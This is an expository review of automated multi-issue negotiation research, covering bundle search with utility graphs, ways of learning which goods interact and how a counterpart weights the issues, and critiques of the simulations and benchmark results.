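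The printed rule also goes wrong with substitutes. If the shop estimates that having both newspapers takes €5 off their value, and the customer asks for both, multiplying −€5 by 1.1 gives −€5.50. The estimated loss grows, although her request indicates that it should shrink. In their verbal description of the rule, Robu and colleagues write instead that such a request should move the effect towards zero. The shop could do this by multiplying negative estimates by 1 − α when she asks for the combination, and by 1 + α when she does not.

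### How close the shop came to the best bundle

For their main test, Robu and colleagues simulated 2,400 negotiations over 50 goods, with interactions in groups of up to four. Each good cost the shop $1 on average, and customers valued it at 10%, 25% or 50% more. The standard deviation of costs, values and interactions ranged from zero to $5. At the widest spread, the interactions were strong and the shop's initial estimates were usually far off. The agreed bundles still achieved about 97% of the maximum gains from trade, and the two sides settled the contents within about 20 rounds, though haggling over the price could take longer.

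The shop started with a graph that contained every interaction between goods that a customer's preferences might include, and its initial estimates were correct on average. Robu and colleagues do not report how well it would have done with those estimates alone, so we cannot tell from the 97% how much it learned from the counter-offers.

Robu's later tests were less favourable. They used 80 interacting pairs among 50 goods, arranged in six shapes. The shop achieved more than 95% of the maximum when the goods fell into five unconnected groups and 94% when the groups formed a ring. When groups shared several goods, the figure fell to around 85%, and some negotiations needed 50 rounds to settle the contents. Results varied so much within each shape that Robu does not consider the differences between shapes statistically significant. But the results suggest that 97% is near the top of the range.

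*Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) applies the same idea to negotiations with many more issues, using edges that can join more than two issues.

### A search that starts with no data

Robu and colleagues compare their 20 rounds with simulated annealing, the method that parties used to escape from local optima in the 100-clause contracts simulated by Klein and colleagues. It needs no knowledge of which clauses interact. Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003), in *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts*, give the probability that a party accepts a change for the worse:

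e^(−loss / T)

T is a "temperature" that falls over time. A party accepts a loss of 5 with 61% probability at T = 10 and with less than 1% probability at T = 1.

Robu and colleagues write that this method takes around 2,000 steps for 50 issues, and Robu later puts it at 2,500. Klein and colleagues themselves report that the parties reached stable results after roughly 800 proposals for 100 issues. Even over 800 rounds, a shop that lost 2% of its customers each round would keep only one in ten million.

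The comparison still favours the utility graph more than it should. In Klein and colleagues' simulated contracts, every clause interacted with every other and no payments were possible. Robu's shop had far fewer interactions to handle and could adjust its price. Robu acknowledges that the two problems are not directly comparable in difficulty. A fair test would give both methods the same customers and also run the graph-based shop without its graph.

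Klein and colleagues had suggested a similar shortcut. If the parties told the mediator which issues depended heavily on each other, the mediator could deal with those groups before the less influential issues. The utility graph contains this information, and the shop does not have to ask the customer for it.

### Finding the edges in past deals

An expert could draw the graph by hand. A music shop, for example, knows which songs come from the same album. Robu and La Poutré (2006), in *Retrieving the Structure of Utility Graphs Used in Multi-Item Negotiation*, showed how a shop could instead recover the graph from anonymous records of past negotiations. They adapted the item-based version of collaborative filtering, the technique behind many online recommendations. This version compares goods rather than customers, so it needs no personal profiles.

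The shop can use one bundle from each negotiation. Robu later chose the customer's opening request, because the final deal also reflects the shop's costs. For each pair of goods, the shop counts how many customers asked for both, for only one, or for neither, and calculates the correlation:

(share asking for both − share₁ × share₂) / √(share₁ × (1 − share₁) × share₂ × (1 − share₂))

Here share₁ and share₂ are the shares of customers who asked for each good. Suppose 30% ask for the set-top box, 30% ask for the film channel and 25% ask for both. If the two choices were unrelated, 9% would ask for both. The correlation is (0.25 − 0.09)/0.21 = 0.76, which suggests the goods are complements. If only 3% asked for both, the correlation would be −0.29, which suggests substitutes.

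A simpler measure, cosine similarity, divides the number of customers who want both goods by the square root of the product of the numbers who want each. It can't be negative, so it can't reveal substitutes, and it can be high for unrelated goods just because they are popular. If 90% of customers want each of two unrelated goods, the goods have a cosine similarity of 0.9 but a correlation of zero. In Robu's tests, correlation recovered about 96% of the true edges from around 1,500 past negotiations when interactions were about as large as the values of single goods. Cosine similarity never recovered much more than 40%.

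The shop then has to decide how many of the strongest correlations to treat as edges. Some of these edges will be false. For example, if the film channel needs the box but competes with a streaming package, few customers will ask for both the box and the package. The shop will then mistake the box and the package for substitutes, although neither affects the other's value.

Robu and La Poutré tested both kinds of error by removing edges from the true graph or adding false ones. If more than about 15% of the true edges were missing, the shop achieved less than 90% of the maximum gains. Starting with three times as many edges as the true graph, so that two thirds were false, reduced the gains by only about 4%. The shop can weaken a false edge when a customer's requests contradict it, but it cannot add a missing one during the talks.

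It therefore makes sense to include more edges than the true graph has. For a graph with 80 true edges and 1,000 past negotiations, Robu recommends keeping about 150 of the 1,225 possible pairs. About 15% of the true edges would still be missing, and the shop would take an average of 40 rounds to reach at least 90% of the maximum gains. If each customer had a 2% chance of leaving per round, however, 55% would have left by then.

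These thresholds are approximate for a real shop. A recovered graph has both missing and false edges, but Robu and La Poutré count only the larger of the two resulting losses when choosing the number of edges. On the other hand, they removed true edges at random, while a shop using correlations would mostly miss weak interactions, which matter less.

### Whether customers share a structure

The method assumes that a shop's customers have largely overlapping graphs. An interaction can vary in strength between customers, and some customers may lack it, but it has to be common enough to show up in the combined records. The simulated customers met this condition because the researchers generated them all from the same graph. The closest evidence on real buyers comes from studies of shopping data, which also show that goods can sell together without being complements.

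*Testing and Identifying Substitution and Complementarity Patterns* (2023) gives the example of people who buy many kinds of organic food because they like organic food, not because one kind makes another more valuable. The same could happen with televised sports. Suppose half of a shop's customers are sports fans, who each have an 80% chance of wanting football and, independently, an 80% chance of wanting tennis. For everyone else, both chances are 20%. Across all customers, 34% want both, compared with 25% if the choices were unrelated. The correlation is 0.36, so the shop would probably draw an edge between football and tennis, even though neither makes the other more valuable.

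The mistake matters when a customer turns down football. If the two sports were complements, tennis would now be worth less to her, and the shop should be more willing to drop it. If she is a fan of one sport and not the other, tennis is worth as much to her as before. The shop should then treat her refusal as evidence about her tastes, and use that evidence as it did when it ranked bundles by expected gains.

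Price changes can help separate the two explanations. Raising the price of one good reduces sales of the other if the two are complements, but not if people merely tend to like both. *SHOPPER* (2017), a statistical model of shopping baskets, relies on frequent price changes to make this distinction. In Robu's design, the bargaining shop opens by posting a price for each good, so it could run the same test by varying these prices between customers and seeing how their opening requests change.

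Substitutes are harder to detect because, as *SHOPPER* points out, shoppers rarely buy most pairs of goods together anyway. If 10 out of 1,000 customers want each of two goods, the shop should expect only 0.1 requests for both by chance, so finding none is almost no evidence that the goods are substitutes. The simulated records were much easier to work with because customers valued the average good above its cost and so asked for many goods at once.

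*Consumer Choice Over Shopping Baskets* (2025) identifies substitutes by looking for goods that have similar complements. Two brands of taco shells, for example, may rarely appear in the same basket, but both sell with taco seasoning. The study also cites a warning by Manzini, Mariotti and Ülkü that two goods can look like substitutes only because people rarely consider them on the same shopping trip. A shop that proposes goods itself can partly guard against this mistake by offering the customer both and seeing what she does.

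These methods can help a shop find a pattern that its customers share, but they do not establish that real customers share one. *Extracting Complements and Substitutes from Sales Data* (2021), for instance, treats correlated tastes as a source of noise and checks its method in a simulated market where the relationships between products are known. This check can show only that the method recovers a shared structure built into the simulation.

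There are reasons to doubt it for some goods. *Testing and Identifying Substitution and Complementarity Patterns* notes that goods usually seen as substitutes can be complements in other contexts, and its model lets the relationship vary with customers' observed characteristics. Suppose half of a newspaper's readers want the print and online editions together, and the other half want only one of them. If the correlation is +0.5 in one half and −0.5 in the other, and both halves are equally keen on each edition, the correlation across all readers is zero. The shop would then draw no edge between the two editions, even though they interact for every reader. A missing edge is the error the shop cannot correct during the talks.

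Robu proposes keeping a separate graph for each sub-population and assigning each customer to a sub-population during the negotiation. An anonymous shop would have to discover the sub-populations from the requests, and would have fewer records for each graph. For example, if it divided 1,500 past negotiations equally among three groups, it would have only 500 to recover each graph from.

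## Trading issues against each other when no price can adjust

If a change makes the bundle worse for the CWI shop's customer, the shop can compensate by lowering the price. Many negotiations have no price to adjust. A ward manager and a nurse settling next month's shifts usually can't pay each other for concessions, and neither can two departments agreeing on a delivery schedule. They can still gain by trading one issue against another, but each trade has to suit both sides without a payment.

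### Efficient deals with different totals

Suppose two departments are choosing between three delivery schedules, and each scores them from 0 to 1.

| Schedule | Department A | Department B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Staggered | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Weekly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The weekly schedule is inefficient because both departments prefer the staggered one. The early and staggered schedules have different totals, but both are Pareto-efficient, since switching from either one to the other would hurt one department.

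If the scores were amounts of money, B could pay A 0.35 to accept the staggered schedule. A would end up with 0.95 and B with 0.25, so both would do better than with the early schedule. Without payments, they can't make this exchange. As with the customer on a limited budget, the option with the highest total is still efficient, but not the only efficient one.

The total also depends on the scale each side uses to score its preferences. If A had scored the schedules from 0 to 3, the early one would have the highest total (2.7 + 0.2 = 2.9), although A's preferences would be the same. Efficiency avoids this problem because it doesn't require adding the two sides' scores. *Let's dans!* (Hindriks, Jonker and Tykhonov, 2011) describes another measure that doesn't depend on the scale, the Nash product, which multiplies the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. If both departments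 would score zero without a deal, the staggered schedule has the highest product on either scale. But using the Nash product to choose a schedule means favouring a particular division of the benefits, which efficiency alone does not require.

### Holding one's own score fixed

An agent can avoid comparing the two sides' scores by looking for a package that is worth the same to itself but more to the counterpart, as in the CWI group's general method. In *Using similarity criteria to make issue trade-offs in automated negotiations*, Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (2002) turned this idea into what they call the trade-off strategy.

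The agent scores each issue from 0 to 1, multiplies the score by a weight for the issue's importance, and adds up the results. The weights sum to 1. To make a new offer, it takes three steps:

1. It calculates the score of its own last offer.
2. It looks for other packages with the same score.
3. It proposes whichever of these is most similar to the counterpart's last offer.

The counterpart presumably finds its own last offer acceptable, so it has a fair chance of accepting something close to it.

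There are usually too many packages to compare them all, so the agent starts its search at the counterpart's last offer and moves in small steps to its own target score. In the main tests, it took 40 steps. At each step, it generated up to 200 random packages that were slightly better for itself and continued from the one most similar to the counterpart's offer.

Faratin and colleagues illustrate the strategy with a car dealer who offers a green car for £27,000 in ten weeks. The customer asks for a yellow one for £21,000 immediately. (The strategy treats the price as one more issue with a weight.) The dealer considers three replies that are equally good for the dealer:

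| Reply | Similarity with 80% of the weight on price | Similarity with 90% on price |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow, £28,132, 5 weeks | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Red, £26,568, 12 weeks | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Violet, £28,506, 7 weeks | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Faratin and colleagues put 80% of the weight on price and split the rest equally between colour and delivery, so the dealer offers the yellow car. (They print 0.83 for the red car because of a mistake in comparing the colours.) In an example added here, price gets 90% and the other two still split the rest equally, so the dealer would offer the red car.

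This calculation should use the customer's weights, because its purpose is to find what she would like. The dealer doesn't know them, and the example uses the dealer's own weights instead.

### What similarity takes for granted

The agent also needs to know how close two values of an issue are. For prices, it can use the difference in pounds. For colours, Faratin and colleagues combine warmth, luminosity and visibility, which makes red much closer to yellow than violet is. The dealer has to assume that the customer sees colours the same way and that she likes a colour less the further it is from the one she requested. The second assumption fails if she wants a yellow car because her taxi firm requires it, since red is then as useless to her as violet.

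In *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* (2008), Hindriks and Tykhonov point out that the strategy treats these similarity functions as public knowledge. This is reasonable for what Hindriks and colleagues call predictable issues, such as price, where a seller knows that buyers prefer to pay less even without knowing how much they care. Colour is less predictable. Hindriks and colleagues note that a strategy's performance can drop drastically when the assumed knowledge doesn't match the counterpart's real preferences. A dealer with records of past negotiations could check the assumption by counting how many customers who asked for yellow later accepted red.

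### How wrong weights hurt the counterpart

Suppose a ward manager and a nurse are negotiating how many night and weekend shifts the nurse will work next month, with up to ten of each. The manager wants as many as possible and values both kinds equally. The nurse wants as few as possible. Nights make up two thirds of her score for a deal and weekends one third, but the manager believes the reverse.

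The manager has proposed five of each, and the nurse has replied with two of each. The manager now looks for a rota that still has ten shifts in total.

| Rota | Manager's score | Nurse's score, as the manager believes | Nurse's true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nights, 5 weekends | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 nights, 2 weekends | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 nights, 8 weekends | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

With the wrong weights, the rota with eight nights is the most similar to the nurse's request, so the manager proposes it. The manager expects it to raise the nurse's score by 0.10, but it lowers her score by 0.10. The nurse can refuse, but the manager has wasted a round and may seem to have ignored what she wants.

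With the right weights, the manager would have proposed two nights and eight weekends, which is better for her and no worse for the ward. A rota with no nights and ten weekends would be better still, at 0.67. The strategy doesn't find it because she asked for two nights, and any departure from her request lowers the similarity, even one in her favour.

Faratin and colleagues tested what happens when an agent misjudges its counterpart's weights in a negotiation over price, quality, time and a penalty. One agent gave half its weight to quality and the other gave half to price. When the search was thorough, knowing the order of the counterpart's priorities worked about as well as knowing the exact weights, while using randomly drawn weights led to significantly worse offers for the counterpart. When the agent considered only five packages at each step, using the exact weights brought the counterpart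 no gain, and using any other weights left it worse off than the original offer. These results come from single cases, so they show that such losses can happen but not how often.

If the agent knows nothing about the counterpart's priorities, Faratin and colleagues recommend assuming that the counterpart weights all issues equally. This can work because the agent still knows its own priorities, so it can give way on issues it cares little about and hold firm on the others. The assumption wouldn't help the ward manager, who values nights and weekends equally. If the nurse were assumed to weight them equally too, every ten-shift rota with at least two of each would be equally similar to her request.

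An agent can do even more damage when it concedes on the wrong issue. Hindriks and colleagues describe negotiations between a police union and New York City in which both sides wanted the police commissioner fired. If either side had offered to keep him as a concession, it would have made what they call an "unfortunate" move, one that leaves both sides worse off.

Faratin and colleagues also ran whole negotiations with a deadline of twenty offers. An agent they call "smart" makes trade-offs until the two sides' offers stop getting closer, then lowers its target score by 0.05. Two smart agents achieved the highest combined score but needed 19 rounds. A smart agent paired with one that alternated between trade-offs and ordinary concessions reached a combined score of 1.27 in 14 rounds. An alternating agent paired with one that only conceded reached 1.08 in 12 rounds. If the talks had a 2% chance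 of breaking off each round, the pair that scored 1.27 would still do better on average than the pair that scored 1.08 (0.96 against 0.84). Faratin and colleagues do not report the natural baseline, a pair in which both agents only conceded.

### Estimating weights from earlier negotiations

In *Learning an Opponent’s Preferences to Make Effective Multi-Issue Negotiation Trade-Offs* (2004), Coehoorn and Jennings add a way to estimate the counterpart's weights. Their agent uses how far the counterpart has just moved on each issue, along with records of earlier negotiations over the same service, possibly with other counterparts. A small move early in the talks suggests that the issue is important to the counterpart. A large move near the deadline can also mean this, if the counterpart is making a last concession to save the deal, so the agent makes a separate estimate for each round.

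The estimate comes from a statistical method called kernel density estimation. Suppose a supplier has moved by 7% on delivery time in round 5. The agent looks up how much weight delivery time had for earlier suppliers that moved by about 7% in that round. It draws a small bell curve (a kernel) around each of these weights and adds the curves together to show how likely each weight is. If the earlier weights were 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, the combined curve has an average of 0.4, which the agent uses as its estimate. Suppliers that moved by 6% or 9% count too, but less. The agent doesn't need a formula that links moves to weights, and it can do most of the calculation before the talks begin.

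However, the records must include the earlier counterparts' weights, which real negotiators keep private. Coehoorn and Jennings trained the method on simulated counterparts whose weights they knew. A company would have to survey its former counterparts or infer their weights another way. The CWI shop had a similar problem because its records contained bids but not valuations.

To measure the benefit, Coehoorn and Jennings had a buyer make a single trade-off and calculated the seller's score for it. They did this once near the start of a negotiation and once later, after the buyer had lowered its target.

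| Buyer's offer | Seller's score, early | Seller's score, late |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trade-off | 0.206 | 0.309 |
| Random choice at each search step | 0.047 | 0.750 |
| Similarity with random weights | 0.217 | 0.714 |
| Similarity with estimated weights | 0.201–0.249 | 0.799–0.830 |
| Similarity with exact weights | 0.278 | 0.830 |

The ranges cover four versions of the test, which differed in how much the buyer knew about the seller's tactics, deadline and limits.

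In the late stage, the estimates worked almost as well as the exact weights, but most of the gain did not depend on them. When the buyer chose at random among the packages it generated on the way back from the seller's offer, the seller's score still rose to 0.750, an increase about 85% as large as with exact weights. Estimating the weights added another 0.05 to 0.08. In the early stage, the buyer's target was so high that few packages could meet it, which left little room for trade-offs. In two of the four versions, the seller's score fell slightly.

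Estimated weights help most when the counterpart's priorities are very unequal. They were significantly better than equal weights for a seller that gave 85% of its weight to one issue, but no better for a seller whose weights were nearly equal. The estimates don't have to be precise, since random errors of up to 0.1 in each weight made no significant difference. In complete negotiations, agents with estimated weights reached better deals than agents that chose at random, but Coehoorn and Jennings did not include equal weights in that comparison.

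### Learning weights during the negotiation

Hindriks and Tykhonov estimate the counterpart's preferences from its offers in the current negotiation, without any past records. Their agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each combining a ranking of the issues by importance with a guess, for each issue, about whether the counterpart wants more, less or some value in between. The ranking determines the issues' weights, which are 2/3 and 1/3 when there are two issues.

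To judge a hypothesis, the agent also needs to know how much the counterpart is currently asking for. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that it opens with its favourite package and then lowers its target by 0.05 each round, so that after four rounds it should propose something it scores at 0.80. A hypothesis becomes more likely if it gives the actual offer a score close to this:

P(offer | hypothesis) ∝ exp(−(score − expected score)² / 2σ²)

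Here σ sets how much deviation the agent allows for. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to multiply each hypothesis's likelihood by its earlier probability, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

The ward manager could use this method to find out whether the nurse cares more about nights or weekends. Suppose the manager starts by giving each possibility a 50% probability and uses σ = 0.1. After four rounds, the nurse offers to work no nights and six weekends. If nights matter more to her, this offer scores 0.80 for her, which is what the manager expects at that point. If weekends matter more, it scores 0.60. The probability that nights matter more therefore rises to 88%. An offer of two nights and two weekends would score 0.80 either way, so the manager would learn nothing from it.

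The method can also give the wrong answer if the counterpart doesn't concede at the assumed rate. Suppose another nurse cares more about weekends and bargains hard. After four rounds she offers to work two nights and no weekends, which she scores at 0.93. If she cared more about nights, she would score it at 0.87, which is closer to the expected 0.80. The manager would therefore assign a 66% probability to her caring more about nights, the same kind of mistake that led to the bad rota.

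*A Scalable Opponent Model Using Bayesian Learning for Automated Bilateral Multi-issue Negotiation* (Chang and Fujita, 2023) loosens the assumption about concessions and reports more accurate estimates in most cases. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from what negotiators say.

Baarslag and colleagues describe a simpler method based on counting. These frequency models assume that a counterpart often repeats the values it likes and rarely changes its position on important issues. If the stubborn nurse kept insisting on no weekends while changing the number of nights, such a model would correctly infer that weekends matter more to her. Recent agents still use this approach, including *ChargingBoul* (2025), which updates its estimates after every offer it receives.

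Hindriks and Tykhonov tested their agent as a dealer in the four-issue negotiation from the trade-off paper. The buyer used the trade-off strategy throughout.

| Dealer's strategy | Dealer's score | Buyer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian learning | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Trade-off with equal weights | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Concession without a model of the buyer | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Both sides did better under either of the more advanced strategies than under simple concession. Compared with the ordinary trade-off strategy, learning the buyer's weights left the dealer 0.05 better off and the buyer 0.01 worse off, so it was not a Pareto improvement. In a job negotiation with five issues, only the learning agents reached a deal close to the best available combinations.

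The full method becomes too slow as the number of issues grows. With ten possible preference shapes for each issue, five issues give 12 million hypotheses and ten issues give about 36 quadrillion. Hindriks and Tykhonov's faster version learns about each weight and each shape separately, so it needs only 200 hypotheses for ten issues. On a ten-issue version of the police negotiation, the faster agent stayed about as close to the efficient deals as the trade-off strategy did, and reached a somewhat better agreement. But without prior knowledge of the issues, it also made some large moves that hurt both sides.

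### Where population data fits in

The ward manager started with 50% for each hypothesis because the manager knew nothing about the nurse. If earlier negotiations showed that 80% of nurses care more about nights, the manager could start from 80% instead. The offer of no nights and six weekends would then raise the probability that this nurse cares more about nights to 97%. If only 20% of nurses cared more about nights, the same offer would raise it to 65%, so one clear offer could outweigh a misleading prior.

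Hindriks and Tykhonov suggest starting from an "average preference profile" based on many negotiators, and were preparing an experiment to test this. But an average can hide opposite preferences, as with the readers of the newspaper's print and online editions, so it would be better to store the share of negotiators who hold each ranking. The manager could then use these shares as starting probabilities. Baarslag and colleagues describe a related method by Rahman and others, which has fewer hypotheses to test because it estimates the weights from past negotiations.

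Population data is most useful when the two sides can exchange only a few offers. If they have time for many, they can find an efficient deal without knowing anything about each other. Each side can propose packages one at a time, from its favourite down. The first package that both have proposed must be efficient, provided neither side is indifferent between any two packages. If another package were better for both, both would have proposed it earlier.

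*MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) discusses a similar strategy, which moves down its list only when the counterpart makes a new proposal. It has no opponent model, yet it outperformed top competition agents in two-party negotiations with additive scores. But with the 121 possible rotas, or the 810,000 possible packages in the four-issue test, the strategy can take far more offers than a person would be willing to make.

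## Performance against different counterparts

In 2004, Somefun and colleagues ran two sets of simulations, one with customers who used the time-dependent tactic and one with customers who played tit-for-tat. Their shop found better bundles and closed more deals with both kinds of customer than a shop that proposed bundles at random. Tests between software agents suggest that a good model of the counterpart helps a little on average, and more when there are many possible packages. There is much less evidence from negotiations with people.

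### The first simulation

The shop sold ten goods, and customers had additive valuations. Somefun and colleagues created 100 populations with different average tastes and drew 100 customers from each. The shop knew how tastes varied in the population, but not what the individual customer liked. A second shop followed the same procedure but proposed neighbouring bundles in random order. Both shops adjusted their search to the customer's bids, so the comparison measures what the population data added.

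The informed shop achieved about 60% of the possible improvement over the starting bundle, which Somefun and colleagues describe as roughly 20% better than random proposals. They don't say whether they mean 20% in relative terms or 20 percentage points, so the shop making random proposals achieved either about 50% or about 40%. The informed shop also closed more deals, in fewer rounds.

These results hold only when the shop readily changes the interest bundle. Somefun and colleagues tried eleven thresholds for making that change, from 0 to 0.5. Raising the threshold a little helped the random shop, because it searched more thoroughly around each bundle before moving on, but raising it further hurt both shops. At 0.5, the gap between the asking price and the customer's bid had to shrink by a third before the shop changed the interest bundle, and the two shops performed almost equally well.

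Each customer opened with an unusual request, asking for all the goods she valued below her average. The subscription customer from the earlier examples values internet at €85, television at €30, live sport at €20 and phone at €15, which average €37.50. She would therefore ask for everything except internet, the good she values most.

Somefun and colleagues chose these openings to leave room for improvement. They point out that the gains from trade also depend on the shop's costs, and that they measured progress from the starting bundle. But the customer values every good missing from such a request more than her average good, so even a random addition has a fair chance of pleasing her. This probably made the task easier for both shops.

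### The second simulation

For the follow-up, Somefun and colleagues used ten populations of 12,000 customers, who now had interdependent valuations. The ten goods fell into three groups. For roughly 20 to 40% of customers, the best bundle matched one of these groups exactly. For most of the others, it was one of the groups with one or two goods added or removed.

Somefun and colleagues simulated each customer with both tactics. They compared a shop that knew the distribution of valuations, one that learned from consecutive bids, and one that proposed neighbouring bundles at random.

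| Customers' tactic | Measure | Known distribution | Learned from bids | Random proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-dependent | Relative gain score | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| | Gains from final bundle | 940 | 863 | 778 |
| | Rounds to reach a deal | 8.0 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| | Deals per 12,000 customers | 10,341 | 10,314 | 9,172 |
| Tit-for-tat | Relative gain score | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| | Gains from final bundle | 876 | 797 | 728 |
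| | Rounds to reach a deal | 4.7 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| | Deals per 12,000 customers | 11,114 | 11,025 | 10,497 |

The three shops ranked in the same order with both kinds of customer. The relative gain scores varied by only about 0.01 between populations, so the differences between shops are unlikely to be due to chance. But random proposals scored about two thirds as high as the informed shop. Much of the improvement therefore came from trying different bundles and watching the customer's bids, which a shop can do without population data.

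The learning shop's averages include negotiations with its early customers, when it had no information about the population. Over the whole run, its advantage over random proposals was about half the informed shop's.

The informed shop closed deals with 86% of time-dependent customers and the random shop with 76%, almost entirely because the informed shop reached agreement faster. If talks have a 2% chance of breaking off each round, 85% of them last at least 8 rounds and 76% last at least 13.7, which is close to the two shops' results. A customer who never walked away would probably have bought from either shop eventually.

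One graph's caption gives higher totals for the learning shop: 11,381 deals with time-dependent customers and 11,554 with tit-for-tat customers. Somefun and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Both sets of figures show more deals with tit-for-tat customers.

### Why tit-for-tat customers settle sooner

A tit-for-tat customer responds to a better bundle with a large concession, so one good proposal can bring the two sides close to agreement. In the earlier example, she raised her bid from €50 to €98.81 after the shop offered to add television for €116.19, which left a gap of €17.38. If the shop keeps cutting its price at the same pace and she matches each cut, they agree three rounds later at about €107.

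This deal has gains from trade of €50. Internet and television without the phone would have produced €60, but the shop didn't look for that bundle because the stall rule stopped triggering new proposals once her bid passed the shop's €80 cost. The time-dependent customer bid only €69 for the bundle with television, so the shop kept searching and found the better one.

Somefun and colleagues also attribute their results to tit-for-tat customers conceding faster, which leaves less time to search. The shop could avoid this by continuing to propose bundles after a sale becomes profitable. It would risk losing a customer who is ready to buy, but that risk is only 2% per round. In the example, a one-round delay would lose about €1 of the €50 on average, for a chance to gain €10 more.

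### What the scores leave out

The relative gain score also counts the final bundles from failed talks, so it understates the informed shop's advantage. With time-dependent customers, the informed shop's final bundles had 21% higher gains from trade than the random shop's. If failed talks count as zero and bundles were equally good on average in successful and failed talks, the informed shop achieved gains of about 810 per customer and the random shop about 594, a difference of 36%. With tit-for-tat customers, the same correction raises the difference from 20% to 27%.

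It also changes how the tactics compare. The informed shop averages about 811 with tit-for-tat customers, almost the same as with time-dependent ones, because the additional deals make up for the less efficient bundles.

Both papers also report a second percentage that is easy to misread. In the first simulation, the informed shop achieved roughly 70% of what Somefun and colleagues call the maximum gains. They calculated this as

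(final bundle's gains − worst bundle's gains) / (best bundle's gains − worst bundle's gains)

The worst bundle usually loses a lot of money, so almost any sensible bundle gets a high score. In the follow-up with time-dependent customers, the informed shop scored 88% and the random shop 81%. A shop that never changed the opening bundle would have scored 66%. The relative gain score is more informative because such a shop would score zero on it.

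A shop that chooses bundles at random is also a weak baseline. Somefun and colleagues did not test a shop that ranked bundles by their average gains in the population and ignored the customer's offers. Because an early offer barely changes the expected gains, such a shop might have done almost as well as theirs. The simulations therefore show that population data helps, but not how much the shop benefits from combining it with the customer's offer.

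In the follow-up, no customer opened with her best bundle, but a real customer sometimes knows exactly what she wants. The shop could then only steer her to a worse bundle, and might do so if she raised her bids slowly. A fairer test would include such customers and measure how often the shop's proposals lose it a sale.

Neither paper reports how the shop and its customers divided the gains. The higher totals therefore don't show that customers were better off, or that the shop earned more per sale.

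### Negotiating with people

Simulated customers consider every proposal and reply according to a formula. KBAgent, which Oshrat, Lin and Kraus presented in 2009, negotiated with people instead. Like the CWI shop, it negotiates with each person only once and relies on records of other people's negotiations. It uses these records to estimate which offers its counterpart is likely to accept or make.

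The review *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) lists two scenarios in which KBAgent negotiated with people, a job interview and a negotiation about tobacco. KBAgent achieved significantly better results than people in both roles, which in the job interview were employer and candidate. The review compares it with QO-agent, an earlier agent that made decisions in a similar way but did not use machine learning. In the same two scenarios, QO-agent had a significant advantage in only one role.

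This suggests that records of other people can help an agent that has never met its counterpart. But an advantage for the agent may not be a Pareto improvement, since KBAgent could have done well either by finding packages that suited both sides or by getting a larger share of the same total. Learning from records is also harder for the shop, which has to find out what different customers like as well as how they bargain. In experiments of this kind, each role normally comes with fixed payoffs, so past sessions mainly show how people with those payoffs behave.

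People rarely exchange more than 20 to 30 offers with an agent. The informed shop in the follow-up averaged eight rounds per deal, well within that limit, but its customers gave a useful reply in every round.

More recent tests also measure what people think of the agent. *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026), from the yearly Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), describes a league in which agents bargain with people using offers and written messages. The organisers completed the league's first full edition in August 2026 and named winners for both individual advantage and subjective evaluation. A shop needs to do well on both, because a customer who gets a good bundle but dislikes the haggling may not come back.

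### How much an opponent model adds

Most ANAC leagues test software agents against each other. Their rankings can't show whether opponent models are worthwhile, because the entries also differ in how they concede and which offers they accept. In *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*, Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues removed these differences by taking the models from several competition agents and testing each one in the same time-dependent agent. In every round, this agent listed packages of similar value to itself and proposed the one the model rated best for the counterpart.

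The experiment covered 17,920 negotiations, with eight counterparts, seven scenarios and four concession speeds. None of the learning models had data from earlier negotiations. Some negotiations had a three-minute limit, so a slow model left time for fewer offers. Others limited the number of rounds but not the time. The table shows the agent's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, with some of the models.

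| Opponent model | Three-minute limit | Limited rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 0.7285 | 0.7235 |
| HardHeaded frequency model | 0.7260 | 0.7196 |
| Smith frequency model | 0.7156 | 0.7199 |
| IAMhaggler Bayesian model | 0.7178 | 0.7111 |
| Scalable Bayesian model | 0.7077 | 0.7124 |
| None | 0.7125 | 0.7050 |

Under the time limit, even perfect knowledge of the counterpart's preferences raised the average score by only 0.016. The best model, HardHeaded, achieved 84% of that increase. The scalable Bayesian model, the faster version by Hindriks and Tykhonov, did worse than no model because its calculations took so long that the agent averaged about 4,800 rounds instead of 7,350. When calculation time didn't count, it did better than no model but still worse than the frequency models.

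Bayesian models were also more sensitive to wrong assumptions. One counterpart proposed all its packages in order of preference. Against it, the scalable Bayesian model lowered the agent's score by 0.054, while the HardHeaded model raised it by 0.006. The Bayesian model assumes that a counterpart concedes by a constant amount each round, but this one conceded by whatever the difference was between one package and the next.

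The average gain varied widely between counterparts. With the HardHeaded model, two of the eight counterparts accounted for 84% of the total gain. The agent's score rose by 0.052 against Gahboninho, a tough bargainer, and by 0.039 against IAMcrazyHaggler, which makes random offers. The model made almost no difference against counterparts that conceded quickly, because they soon accept many packages and the agent doesn't have to choose carefully. A model also didn't help against the HardHeaded agent, which has its own model and can find efficient packages without the other side's help.

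Perfect knowledge raised the score by only 0.001 in the smallest scenarios but by 0.041 in a travel negotiation with 188,160 possible packages. The gain was also larger in scenarios where most packages were far from efficient. Baarslag and colleagues report correlations for both effects, but the two are hard to separate because there were only seven scenarios and the largest, the travel negotiation, also had many inefficient packages.

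These conditions are very different from a shop's. The software agents exchanged offers for about 7,000 rounds on average, and five of the seven scenarios had fewer possible packages than that. The CWI shop had 1,023 bundles and reached a deal in about eight rounds. Information about the customer should help the shop more than these averages suggest, although the shop has less time to collect it.

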